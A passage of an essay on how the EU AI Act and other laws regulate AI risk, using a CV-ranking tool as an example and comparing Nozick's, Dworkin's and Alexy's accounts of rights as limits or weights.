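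None of this exempts the CV ranker, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they would do a job, which is what the ranker does.

Simpler tools are more likely to be exempt. The Commission would exempt software that organises information from CVs in a database recruiters can search, and a tool that checks whether an applicant is a member of the bar. But it classifies a tool as high-risk if the tool searches CV databases and social media for a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The searchable database and the shortlisting tool can be hard to distinguish. A database that sorts its search results by relevance already produces something like a ranking, and a provider who wants the exemption has an obvious reason to call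 this a search function. Splitting the product into modules that look harmless shouldn't secure the exemption, since the Commission assesses them together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for those reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

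### Reducing the risk and accepting the rest

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider of the ranker has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse. For example, a recruiter with 2,000 applications might never look below the top five, regardless of the instructions. The provider then estimates the risks, adds what it learns from customers' experience, and takes measures to address them.

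The provider must take the measures in a set order. First, it must eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. If the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which often come from illness or childcare, the provider could stop it from using those gaps. The provider then adds controls for the risks that remain, such as showing recruiters a random sample of low-ranked CVs, and finally gives the employer information and training. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance.

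The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement or set a numerical threshold. In practice the provider decides, at least until an authority disagrees. Suppose the ranker still rejects one applicant in 2,000 for a reason connected with a disability. Whether that rate is acceptable isn't a technical question. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) count setting acceptable risk levels among the most critical value choices under the Act, and call for more political debate so that such choices have democratic legitimacy.

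Safety engineers aim to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this standard, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. If retraining the ranker on better data would cost €200,000 a year and prevent 20 wrongful rejections, an engineer would ask whether €10,000 is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing one.

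Whether the Act allows the question is less certain. "As far as technically feasible" contains no limit on cost. Taken literally, it would oblige the provider to keep improving the design as long as any improvement was possible, which could delay a product indefinitely. But the article also refers to "appropriate" measures, and EU law in general requires proportionality, so providers can probably give some weight to cost. Discrimination law sets a firmer limit. A provider's careful risk management does not excuse an employer who unlawfully rejects a disabled applicant, and the provider could hardly call a known pattern of such rejections acceptable.

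The provider doesn't have to comply with any of this for another year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. For now, then, a provider needn't even document a claim that its tool is exempt. Certain deployers will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and that duty starts on the same date, 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A town council would need such an assessment for the CV ranker, but most private employers would not. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

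### Multiplying, or starting with severity

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A system's risk can be calculated as the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all possible harms E, where P(E) is the probability of a harm and s(E) is its severity. A regulator who used this formula would classify a system as high-risk if the total exceeded some threshold. A weakness of the formula is that even an extreme harm adds little to the total if it is improbable enough.

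Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a different method, which they call severity-first. The regulator first sets aside every system whose harms are too mild to matter, however common those harms are, and estimates probabilities only for the rest. A severe harm may still lead to a lower classification if it turns out to be very improbable.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let severity run from 0 to 1,000, and compare the CV ranker with a tool that schedules interviews.

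| Tool | Harm to an applicant | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Drops a few places because the tool misreads a date | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| CV ranker | Loses the job because of a disability | 0.0005 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Interview scheduler | Gets an inconvenient time | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |

The ranker's expected risk is 0.3 and the scheduler's is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the scheduler is high-risk and the ranker is not. Suppose instead that a severity-first regulator considers only harms of severity 100 or more, and classes a system as high-risk if the probability of such a harm is above one in 10,000. The ranker has such a harm, with a probability of five in 10,000, so it is high-risk. The scheduler is not, because it has no harm that severe.

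The second result is the sensible one, and it matches the law. Rankers are high-risk, and the Commission's draft exempts scheduling tools. That match proves little by itself, since other thresholds would have given other results. Gasiola and colleagues have better evidence in Article 5, which bars police from using live face recognition outside the exceptions without requiring anyone to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. The article's ban on manipulation does refer to likelihood, but only the likelihood of significant harm.

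Their account of Article 6(3) is weaker. They treat the exemption as the second step, where a low probability can remove a system from the high-risk class. If the Commission's reading is right, the exemption depends on the kind of task the tool performs, and no one estimates a probability.

They also place severity-first within a wider balancing of four quantities: the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the amount by which regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities. The right class is the lowest one that brings the balance to an acceptable level. They apply this even to the prohibited practices, and explain the medical exception to the ban on emotion recognition by the importance of its purpose. This is a plausible account of what the legislators did, but it would be misleading as advice to a company, which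 can't redo the calculation for itself.

### Risk hacking

Anyone allowed to calculate their own risk score has a reason to calculate it favourably. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They predict it from the incentives in the Act but don't report an actual case. The CV ranker offers several opportunities for risk hacking.

A risk score depends partly on which event is assessed. If a tool that ranks applicants has a 0.0005 probability of wrongly rejecting any given applicant because of a disability, and 40,000 people a year apply through it, it will wrongly reject about 20 of them. The probability that this happens to at least one person is almost 100 per cent. Both probabilities are correct, but a provider that wants a low score will report the first. The same choice arises with social media, where a single post may do a user's mental health very little harm but thousands of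 posts may do a lot.

The provider can also choose the estimate. In reality it doesn't know the figure of 0.0005 and has to test. Suppose that it runs 500 test applications and finds no wrongful rejection, which is quite likely (78 per cent) at that error rate. It could then use any of these:

| Estimate after 500 clean tests | Probability | Expected risk of the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0.1 |
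| Bayesian estimate that starts with every rate equally likely | 0.002 | 0.9 |
| Upper end of a 95 per cent confidence bound | 0.006 | 2.5 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the ranker is low-risk under the first estimate and high-risk under the other two, though all three use the same data. None of the three is a mistake, because a statistician who reports the observed frequency is answering a different question from one who reports how bad the rate could still be.

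The worst incentive is to test very little, because a provider that uses the observed frequency of wrongful rejections as their probability is likely to make its product look safer by running fewer tests. With 50 tests, it has a 98 per cent chance of finding no wrongful rejection and reporting a probability of zero. With 10,000 tests, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

A regulator could reverse this by requiring the upper bound. The ranker would then score about 24 after fifty clean tests and 0.3 after 5,000, so companies would benefit from testing more. But a small company with a harmless product might not be able to afford the tests needed to prove it harmless. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which at least makes it hard to hide unfavorable ones.

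The ranker's provider also can't find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled people without knowing which applicants are disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended an existing permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, where strictly necessary, to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. But the amendment creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Other provisions of the Act impose that duty on providers of high-risk systems, but not on a provider that has declared its tool exempt, which therefore doesn't have to collect the evidence that could show the declaration was wrong.

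How much this matters in practice again depends on Article 6(3). If the Commission is right that there is no separate risk test, a provider gains nothing from a low risk score at the classification stage and will instead try to describe the product's function favourably. An authority can check a description against the product more easily than it can check a probability. Scores still matter under Article 9, because the provider estimates the risks, sets the thresholds and judges the result.

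### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A list of uses doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. For the most capable models, the EU AI Act instead requires providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from these models' capabilities. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can do this.

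Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a provider writes a framework for assessing and controlling risk. The provider must always consider four risks: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it defines tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities. A model might reach one tier, for example, if it gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The provider also decides in advance when the risk becomes unacceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. It then evaluates the model, and may continue to develop or release it only if it finds the risks acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

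Defining tiers by capability is similar to a severity-first approach. A model that can help make a pathogen belongs in the tier for that capability, even if nobody knows how many users would want that help. This prevents risk hacking through a convenient estimate of a probability that nobody can measure. A larger opportunity for risk hacking remains because the provider draws up the tiers.

The code is meant to make this harder by regulating who decides inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant commitment, under which the provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the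 provider must promote a "healthy risk culture". Separating the roles should mean that the manager who wants to release a model isn't the only person who checks whether it is safe, although they all still work for the same company.

The European Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the code lacks their main legal advantage, a presumption that providers who follow them comply with the Act. Uuk describes an open letter in which several organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about evaluation results.

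### How much testing is proportionate?

A regulator that doesn't trust a provider's score can demand more tests. EU law limits these demands through the principle of proportionality, which binds the AI Office like any other EU body. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy forum in *Science*, works out what the principle requires. It draws on workshops that the AI Office organised. Several of the paper's authors work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

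An evaluation must first be suitable, meaning it must provide a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, concern the specific risk, and follow good measurement practice. A regulator can no longer learn much from a test once every new model gets full marks, or from one that every model fails.

An evaluation must also be necessary, in the sense that no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the provider's systems. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the information gained.

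Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that criminals use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three sets of tests. HonestCyberEval gives the model the code segments in which researchers have planted flaws, so it is cheap but unrealistic. BountyBench more closely resembles security experts' work and requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws, gives the most reliable statistics, and appears to cost the most. All three are suitable, and each includes tests that count as necessary because neither of the other sets provides the same level of information at a lower cost.

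The first two requirements exclude none of the three tests, so the choice depends on balancing. Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, because a model that can't exploit a flaw even when shown where it is would be very unlikely to do so in the real world. If the model succeeds, or if there are other signs of danger, the regulator moves on to the more expensive tests until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

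This is a reasonable way to save effort on weak models. It saves much less on the strongest ones, which had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities by late 2026, according to the open letter that Uuk describes. They would pass the quick test, so the regulator would still need the more laborious ones. A failure is also informative only if the testers elicited the model's best performance.

If testing continues until the regulator is confident, a provider gains nothing by collecting little data, because having less data leads to more tests. Mougan and colleagues connect this useful side effect of the stopping rule with the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before a danger is certain, and they give the principle considerable weight.

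They also want the burden measured relative to the provider's size and capacity, which is more questionable. This is fair in that a test costing €1 million means little to a large company and may ruin a small one, but a dangerous model is no less dangerous because a small company made it. They add that constraints count for less if they are self-inflicted, so a company that has set itself an impossible release date shouldn't get an easier test. They offer no formula for the balancing, which they say takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". That judgment compares the information from a test with the test's burden, and doesn't explicitly include the model's usefulness to its customers.

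### Risk-based laws outside the EU

Other legislatures have made different choices about what to leave to the company. Colorado's AI act of 2024, in its original form, covered tools like the CV ranker. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and presumed they had done so if they took listed steps such as risk management and impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect.

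South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, is closer to the EU's. It imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring tools. But it has no list of prohibited practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000.

California's SB 53, which took effect the same month, applies only to the most capable models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law imposes no general duty of reasonable care, which was central to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer whose framework commits it to little therefore has modest obligations, although anyone can read and criticise the framework.

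The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This clause was worded as a prohibition, but to know whether it applied, a developer would have had to estimate how likely and how severe the harm was, and then decide how much risk was reasonable. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the clause and brought the act close to California's law.

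## Rights as limits and rights as weights

Risk-weighted laws require someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. Few people object to this when the harm is minor, such as a misread date on a CV, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone may weigh harm to a person's rights against a benefit at all. Robert Nozick and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought of a right as a limit on what others may do for the common good. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy thinks of a right as a weight, which may be heavy but must still be balanced against other considerations. Courts have used both ideas, sometimes in the same judgment.

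### Nozick on separate persons

Nozick based side-constraints on the separateness of persons. He argued that a dentist's patient gains from her own pain, but that a society is not a being that suffers and then benefits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on Nozick, this argument is too quick, because a utilitarian, who seeks the greatest total welfare, needn't believe in a social being. She can hold that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that the dentist's patient is just a case in which all of it falls within one life. Nozick therefore has to show that gains make up for losses only within a life. Even if he shows this, it follows only that nobody can justify a sacrifice by pointing to the total, not that the victim has a right against it. To establish the right, Nozick appeals to respect, since whoever sacrifices a person ignores the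 fact that this is the only life that person has. The encyclopedia finds his material suggestive but not compelling.

A person can waive a Nozickian right, as a boxer does by stepping into the ring. The EU ban on reading emotions at work has no exception for consent, so a job applicant who wants software to measure her enthusiasm cannot agree to it. Nozick strongly opposed paternalism and would probably have objected to this ban, even though it has the structure he described. The ban on sexual deepfakes fits his theory much better because explicit consent lifts it. A defender of the emotion ban can reply that an applicant who needs the job is hardly free to refuse.

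Nozick also wavered over compensation. In one chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he lets people cross another person's boundaries without consent if they compensate that person in full, except where full compensation is impossible or very difficult. He admits in the same chapter that such a system uses people as means. If compensation were enough, an employer could scan every applicant's face and pay each €50 for the discomfort, but Article 5 has no exception for employers who compensate applicants.

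### Dworkin's trumps

Dworkin argued in "Taking Rights Seriously" (The New York Review of Books, December 1970) that New York City may stop motorists from driving up Lexington Avenue if its officials believe, on sound evidence, that the gain to the many outweighs the inconvenience to the few. He held that the same reasoning cannot justify silencing a speaker, even if the government thinks the speech will do more harm than good. If it could, there would be no point in calling free speech a right, because the speaker would have no more protection than the motorist.

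Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes rights from collective goals. A right is a reason to protect a particular person's liberty or resources even when doing so serves no other political aim. A collective goal such as economic efficiency permits trade-offs, so a government can give one person less if the total goes up. Dworkin later described a right as "a trump over the kind of trade-off argument that normally justifies political action" (quoted in Möller 2017, *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*).

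Dworkin's trumps are weaker than Nozick's constraints. Dworkin accepted that a government may override a right to protect the rights of others or to prevent a catastrophe. It may also override a right for a clear and major public benefit, but only if the right is not among the most important. He rejected overriding a right just because the community would be somewhat better off. On that test, a vendor could not defend emotion recognition on the ground that it improves hiring, but an employer might defend it as a way to prevent train crashes. The exception for safety purposes in Article 5 draws roughly the same line.

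Möller would drop the word "trump". He points out that some of the worst violations of rights have little to do with the community's welfare. For example, a state that punishes gay sex may sincerely believe it is saving the people it punishes from sin. He thinks Dworkin's lasting contribution was his account of dignity, which holds that every life matters equally and that each person is responsible for making a success of their own. Möller thinks this account supplies the moral foundation that balancing tests lack, and he therefore considers Dworkin an ally of balancing.

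### One violation to prevent several

Suppose a charity wants to help women find sexual deepfakes of themselves. It would scrape faces from all over the internet, build a recognition database and alert anyone whose face appears in a fake. Article 5 bans the database, even though building it would help to stop thousands of instances of another prohibited practice.

If violating a right is so bad, it seems irrational to forbid one violation that would prevent several others. Philosophers call the general form of this problem the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Nozick saw the problem himself, and the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells his example of wronging one innocent person to stop a mob from wronging many.

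His reply was that rights express a status. If a bystander may kill one person to save three, then nobody is inviolable, including the three, because anyone may be killed to save enough others. Permitting the killing would save three lives but remove a protection that all four had. This explains why a constraint is not just a goal, but it may not persuade the three, who could reasonably accept a slightly lower status in exchange for a longer life.

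Another reply is that wrongs to different people don't add up, since no one suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out that if wrongs don't add up, harms don't either, and five deaths are no worse than one. There would then be no reason to turn a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, and no reason not to turn it from the one towards the five, conclusions that few deontologists accept.

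Many say that each person's duty concerns their own conduct. A doctor has a duty not to kill, which differs from a duty to keep the number of killings low. This view seems self-absorbed to critics because it requires people to avoid doing wrong themselves even while the world gets worse.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the account of norms that comes closest to how a statute works. He holds that a norm gives people a reason to obey it and also removes certain other reasons from consideration. A judge who applies the scraping ban to the charity leaves its benefits out of her decision rather than finding them too small. This accurately describes what a ban does, but it doesn't give a legislature a reason to want one.

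Unlike Nozick's bystander, a legislature has to make a rule for everybody who claims to be preventing something worse, and every company with a face database could make that claim. A legislature that cared only about minimising violations might choose a ban without exceptions if it expected more false claims than true ones. Nozick's reason is different. If authorities became good at telling honest charities from dishonest companies, this legislature should let the charity scrape, but Nozick still should not, because he left open an exception only for catastrophe.

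### Alexy and the proportionality test

Alexy developed his view from the case law of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He calls constitutional rights "principles", by which he means requirements that the state realise something as far as the facts and the competing principles allow. He contrasts them with commands that people either obey or break. (He calls those "rules", in a different sense from Kaplow's.)

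The proportionality test, which Mougan and colleagues applied to AI evaluations, follows from this. A city might want to use a machine-learning model to choose which households to inspect for benefit fraud. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. The model is suitable if it finds fraud better than the city would without it, and necessary unless a less intrusive method, such as comparing addresses with the population register, would find just as much. The last step requires that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one.

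The requirements of suitability and necessity rule out only the harm that the city could spare the families without setting back its aim. The hard choices all come in the last step, balancing the remaining harm against that aim.

Alexy thinks judges can take that last step rationally because they can usually tell a light interference from a moderate or serious one. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes lightly with their business, and banning tobacco would interfere seriously. He also relies on a 1992 case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court found that damages were a serious interference with free expression. It rejected them for the first phrase, which belonged to a running joke and hurt him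 moderately at most, but allowed them for the second, which humiliated him.

### The weight formula and an opaque model

Alexy later turned this reasoning into a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right and the bottom line the competing principle. I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right, and I₂ is the harm to the competing principle if the state did not act. A is a principle's abstract weight, apart from the case (life counts for more than the freedom to drive fast), and R is the reliability of the evidence. Intensity and abstract weight can be 1, 2 or 4. The numbers double because Alexy believes the case against interfering with a right grows stronger as the interference deepens. Reliability is 1 for certain evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for a claim that is merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the right prevails. If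 it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is 1, there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose.

Suppose the city's model singles out immigrant families, a serious interference (4), and the money it saves is a moderate benefit (2). The abstract weights are equal, so they cancel out.

| Evidence that it singles out immigrants | Evidence that it saves money | Right against benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
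| Certain (1) | Certain (1) | 4 against 2 | The right prevails |
| Plausible (½) | Certain (1) | 2 against 2 | Stalemate |
| Not evidently false (¼) | Certain (1) | 1 against 2 | The city may use the model |
| Not evidently false (¼) | Not evidently false (¼) | 1 against ½ | The right prevails |

The model and the families are the same in every row. A city that audits its model and proves the bias moves from the third row to the first and has to give the model up, while a city that never audits can keep it. With an opaque model, most cases may fall in the third row, because savings show in the accounts but bias may appear only in a large sample of decisions that outsiders cannot get. Some critics also object that privacy and money have no common scale.

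Alexy replies that the more serious an interference with a right is, the more certain the premises supporting it must be. He calls this the second law of balancing. The city's case depends on the premise that its model does not single out immigrant families. The city cannot be certain of this because it has only sampled the model's behaviour, and that doubt counts against its case.

That is the better answer, but the table doesn't produce it. The table discounts the harm because the families cannot prove it, whereas the second law would leave the harm at 4 until the city showed it was smaller. The formula cannot determine who must produce the evidence, so someone has to decide that before multiplying.

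Judges have tended to put the burden on the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people for possible benefit fraud. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the court could not check how it worked. Partly for that reason, the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance with private life, without first finding that the system had discriminated against anyone. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that air passengers could not be screened by self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because a passenger might never learn why the program had flagged him and so could not challenge the result effectively.

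The second law protects whoever the state interferes with, which isn't always the person being assessed by the model. When the EU bans a vendor from selling emotion recognition to employers, it restricts the vendor's freedom to do business. Taken strictly, the second law would then require solid evidence that the product does harm, and the vendor would benefit from the product's opacity. Alexy avoids much of this problem by allowing legislatures some discretion over uncertain facts, and the Court of Justice allows them a great deal. In *Fedesa* (1990) it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, although the veterinary medicines industry argued that science had shown them to be safe. A ban on an economic activity must be proportionate, but the judges asked only whether this one was manifestly inappropriate. The bans in Article 5 are open to the same review. A company cannot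 justify breaking a ban by pointing to its product's benefits, but it can argue in court that the legislature weighed those benefits so badly that the ban is invalid.

### What courts refuse to weigh

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights combines the ideas of rights as weights and rights as limits. A restriction of a right must be proportionate, and it must also respect the "essence" of the right. Koen Lenaerts, the president of the Court of Justice, argued in 2019 that a measure that damages the essence is unlawful, with no need for balancing.

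The leading case is *Schrems I* (2015). Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, objected to Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance there. The Court invalidated the European Commission decision that allowed such transfers. It held that legislation giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and it did not weigh this against the terrorist attacks such access might prevent.

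A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court had instead decided the case on proportionality. An EU directive made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The Court found the essence of the right intact because the companies did not keep the content of the messages. It still declared the directive invalid as disproportionate, because the directive covered practically everyone and did not adequately limit access to the records. The line between content and records is not obviously the right one, since, as the Court noted, such records can reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle quite precisely.

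Alexy thinks that the essence of a right is what remains after correct balancing. On his account, the judges in *Schrems I* skipped the balancing because the result was obvious. Lenaerts's account also fits the judgment. The two could lead to different rulings only if general surveillance proved extraordinarily effective, because Alexy would then have to balance and might permit surveillance that Lenaerts would still have to forbid.

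In 2006, the German Constitutional Court ruled on the Aviation Security Act, which parliament had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane if this was the only way to stop it from being used to kill people. The court held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would treat them as mere objects and violate their human dignity and right to life. The government's side argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, but the court answered that a life has the same protection however short it will be. It dismissed as unrealistic the suggestion that people accept such a risk by boarding a plane. It also held that the state had a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution permits.

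Some deontologists would have allowed shooting down the plane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which hastening an unavoidable death differs from causing one, so a rescuer may cut the rope to a falling climber who would otherwise drag him down too. The air force also would not have been using the passengers as a means, because destroying an empty plane would have saved the people on the ground just as well.

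The court applied proportionality to a plane carrying only the attackers. It considered shooting them down proportionate in principle, because they had created the danger and could end it by giving up. It still struck down the entire power, because parliament also lacked the competence to create it. The judges left open whether the absolute part of the ruling would still apply if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself.

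Alexy can accommodate much of this. He has argued that dignity outweighs competing principles under so many conditions that its priority looks absolute. That may be true, but an official tracking a hijacked plane needs to know whether he may weigh dignity against other principles again, and the court ruled that he may not.

### Is the AI Act about rights or about risk?

The EU presents the AI Act as a risk-based law that protects fundamental rights. Its critics attack both halves of this description.

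Ebers (2024), a law professor, argues in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act is not risk-based enough. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the research. Ebers complains that legislators chose the bans and the high-risk categories through political compromise, with little evidence of actual harm. He makes the same complaint about the compute threshold for general-purpose models, and says France and Germany lobbied to set it high enough to spare Mistral and Aleph Alpha. He also objects that the Act covers predictable software as well as machine learning, so safer designs carry the same burdens.

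Ebers's main complaint is that the AI Act, unlike EU law on medical devices, doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Under medical device law, for example, a manufacturer can defend an opaque diagnostic model by showing that its greater accuracy outweighs the drawbacks of not understanding it. Ebers found it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same defence. He concedes that the European Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, but he wants benefits weighed separately against risks rather than treated as one factor among many.

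Yet Ebers also believes that risk regulation is poorly suited to fundamental rights. He argues that conduct either violates a right or doesn't, and that averaging over a population can hide immense harm to individuals. These criticisms are in tension. Weighing benefits separately would suit a diagnostic tool, but for a hiring tool that discriminates, it would worsen the problem he identifies.

Others think risk has already displaced rights. Before the Commission published its proposal, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021), who all worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, warned in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* against leaving risk reduction to companies with an interest in selling the technology. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) compare the finished Act with the GDPR and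 conclude that the move from rights to risk undermines the Act's protection of human rights. The GDPR lets people demand a copy of their data from a company whether or not its processing is risky, whereas an AI system outside the AI Act's listed categories carries almost no duties, even if it wrongs someone. *The European Union's AI Act*, a handbook chapter, adds that many key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. The Act does not replace the GDPR, though, so risk has displaced rights more in the new law than in the protection people have overall.

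Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, doubt that rights drove European technology law in the first place. They mainly dispute the account of Anu Bradford, a law professor whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) presents that law as driven by rights. Mei and Sag compare EU and American law on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation, and argue that Europe regulates mainly to keep a union of many states stable. In their view, rights are tools for managing risk and balancing interests. They argue that Europeans must show the merits of their model rather than assume them, but don't claim that American law is better.

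In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci compares two procedures. Under the GDPR, a company that cannot reduce a high risk to individuals must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. Under the AI Act, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, but they file a summary and need not wait for approval. Gauci therefore advises companies to build an "evidence machine" and not to expect a veto in favour of individuals. He makes an exception for the AI Act's bans.

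That exception matters because the scraping ban is such a veto. Mei and Sag's argument also has a gap, because they treat balancing as a sign that rights are not the real motive, while on Alexy's theory balancing is how a state takes rights seriously. Brink's *Two Conceptions of Rights* (2024) describes a similar conception in moral philosophy, on which rights are important reasons that often, but not always, settle a question. A law can be rights-based in that sense without treating any right as an absolute limit. Dworkin separated the force of a right within a theory from the explanation of how it came to be there, so a law's history does not settle whether it is rights-based either. Even if the EU banned face scraping to keep its single market in order, the ban would still protect people's faces.

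Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, defends the Act on similar lines, arguing that fundamental rights work in it as legal thresholds and procedural triggers. The Commission's criteria for new bans are a fair example, since they refer to Charter rights and not to probability. Vargas and De Gregorio see a wider trend of European risk regulation of digital technology relying more on constitutional values and less on scientific evidence. If they are right, the missing evidence that Ebers counts as a defect is partly deliberate.

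An individual's protection under the Act depends on which article applies. If a company scrapes images of a woman's face for a database, she can complain to an authority, and the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the database is useful. A job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking system can also complain, and the Act entitles her to an explanation if the ranking significantly affected her. But the provider can reply that it reduced the risk as far as feasible and that the residual risk is acceptable. To get a court ruling that the employer wronged her, she has to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

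## Can rights and benefits be put on one scale?

The provider of the CV ranker has to judge the system's residual risk as a whole, including both rejections connected with disability and misread dates. If benefits count too, so do the hours that recruiters save. Money is the usual measure for comparing such different things. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. It did not put a monetary figure on the effects on fundamental rights.

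Critics of balancing often call rights and benefits "incommensurable", which can mean three things. The first is that the two have no common unit, so nobody can say how much privacy equals a euro. The second, stronger claim is that no ranking exists, so neither is better and they aren't equal. The third is that it is wrong to trade one for the other, however they rank. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, finds six uses of the word in ethics, but reserves it for the lack of a common unit and calls the lack of any ranking "incomparability".

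### No unit, no ranking, no trade

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. Mathematicians later put both lengths on the scale of real numbers, but even without a common unit, people could see that the diagonal was longer. Similarly, a judge can say that a year in prison is worse than a month of curfew, even though she can't say how many times worse.

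American lawyers have argued about the lack of a common unit mainly when discussing cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency converts a rule's effects into dollars and compares the totals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that a single measure misdescribes things that people value in different ways. In Chang's example, a parent who valued a child and a beach holiday on the same scale would have to see them as differing only in how much value they have. Matthew Adler, another law professor, defended cost-benefit analysis as a procedure. He argued that an agency can use dollars because they lead to better decisions than the alternatives, without believing that dollars make an outcome good. Aristotle had hinted at a similar view when he denied that money measures all value but thought an agreed currency might do for practical purposes.

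The claim that some trades are wrong has little to do with whether the things traded can be measured in the same units. Joseph Raz imagines someone offering a husband a large sum to leave his wife for a month. Most husbands would be indignant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Raz thinks people can have companionship only if they refuse to compare it with money, not that companionship is worth more. A husband who accepts the offer isn't capable of companionship in Raz's sense, though he hasn't miscalculated.

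### The small-improvement argument

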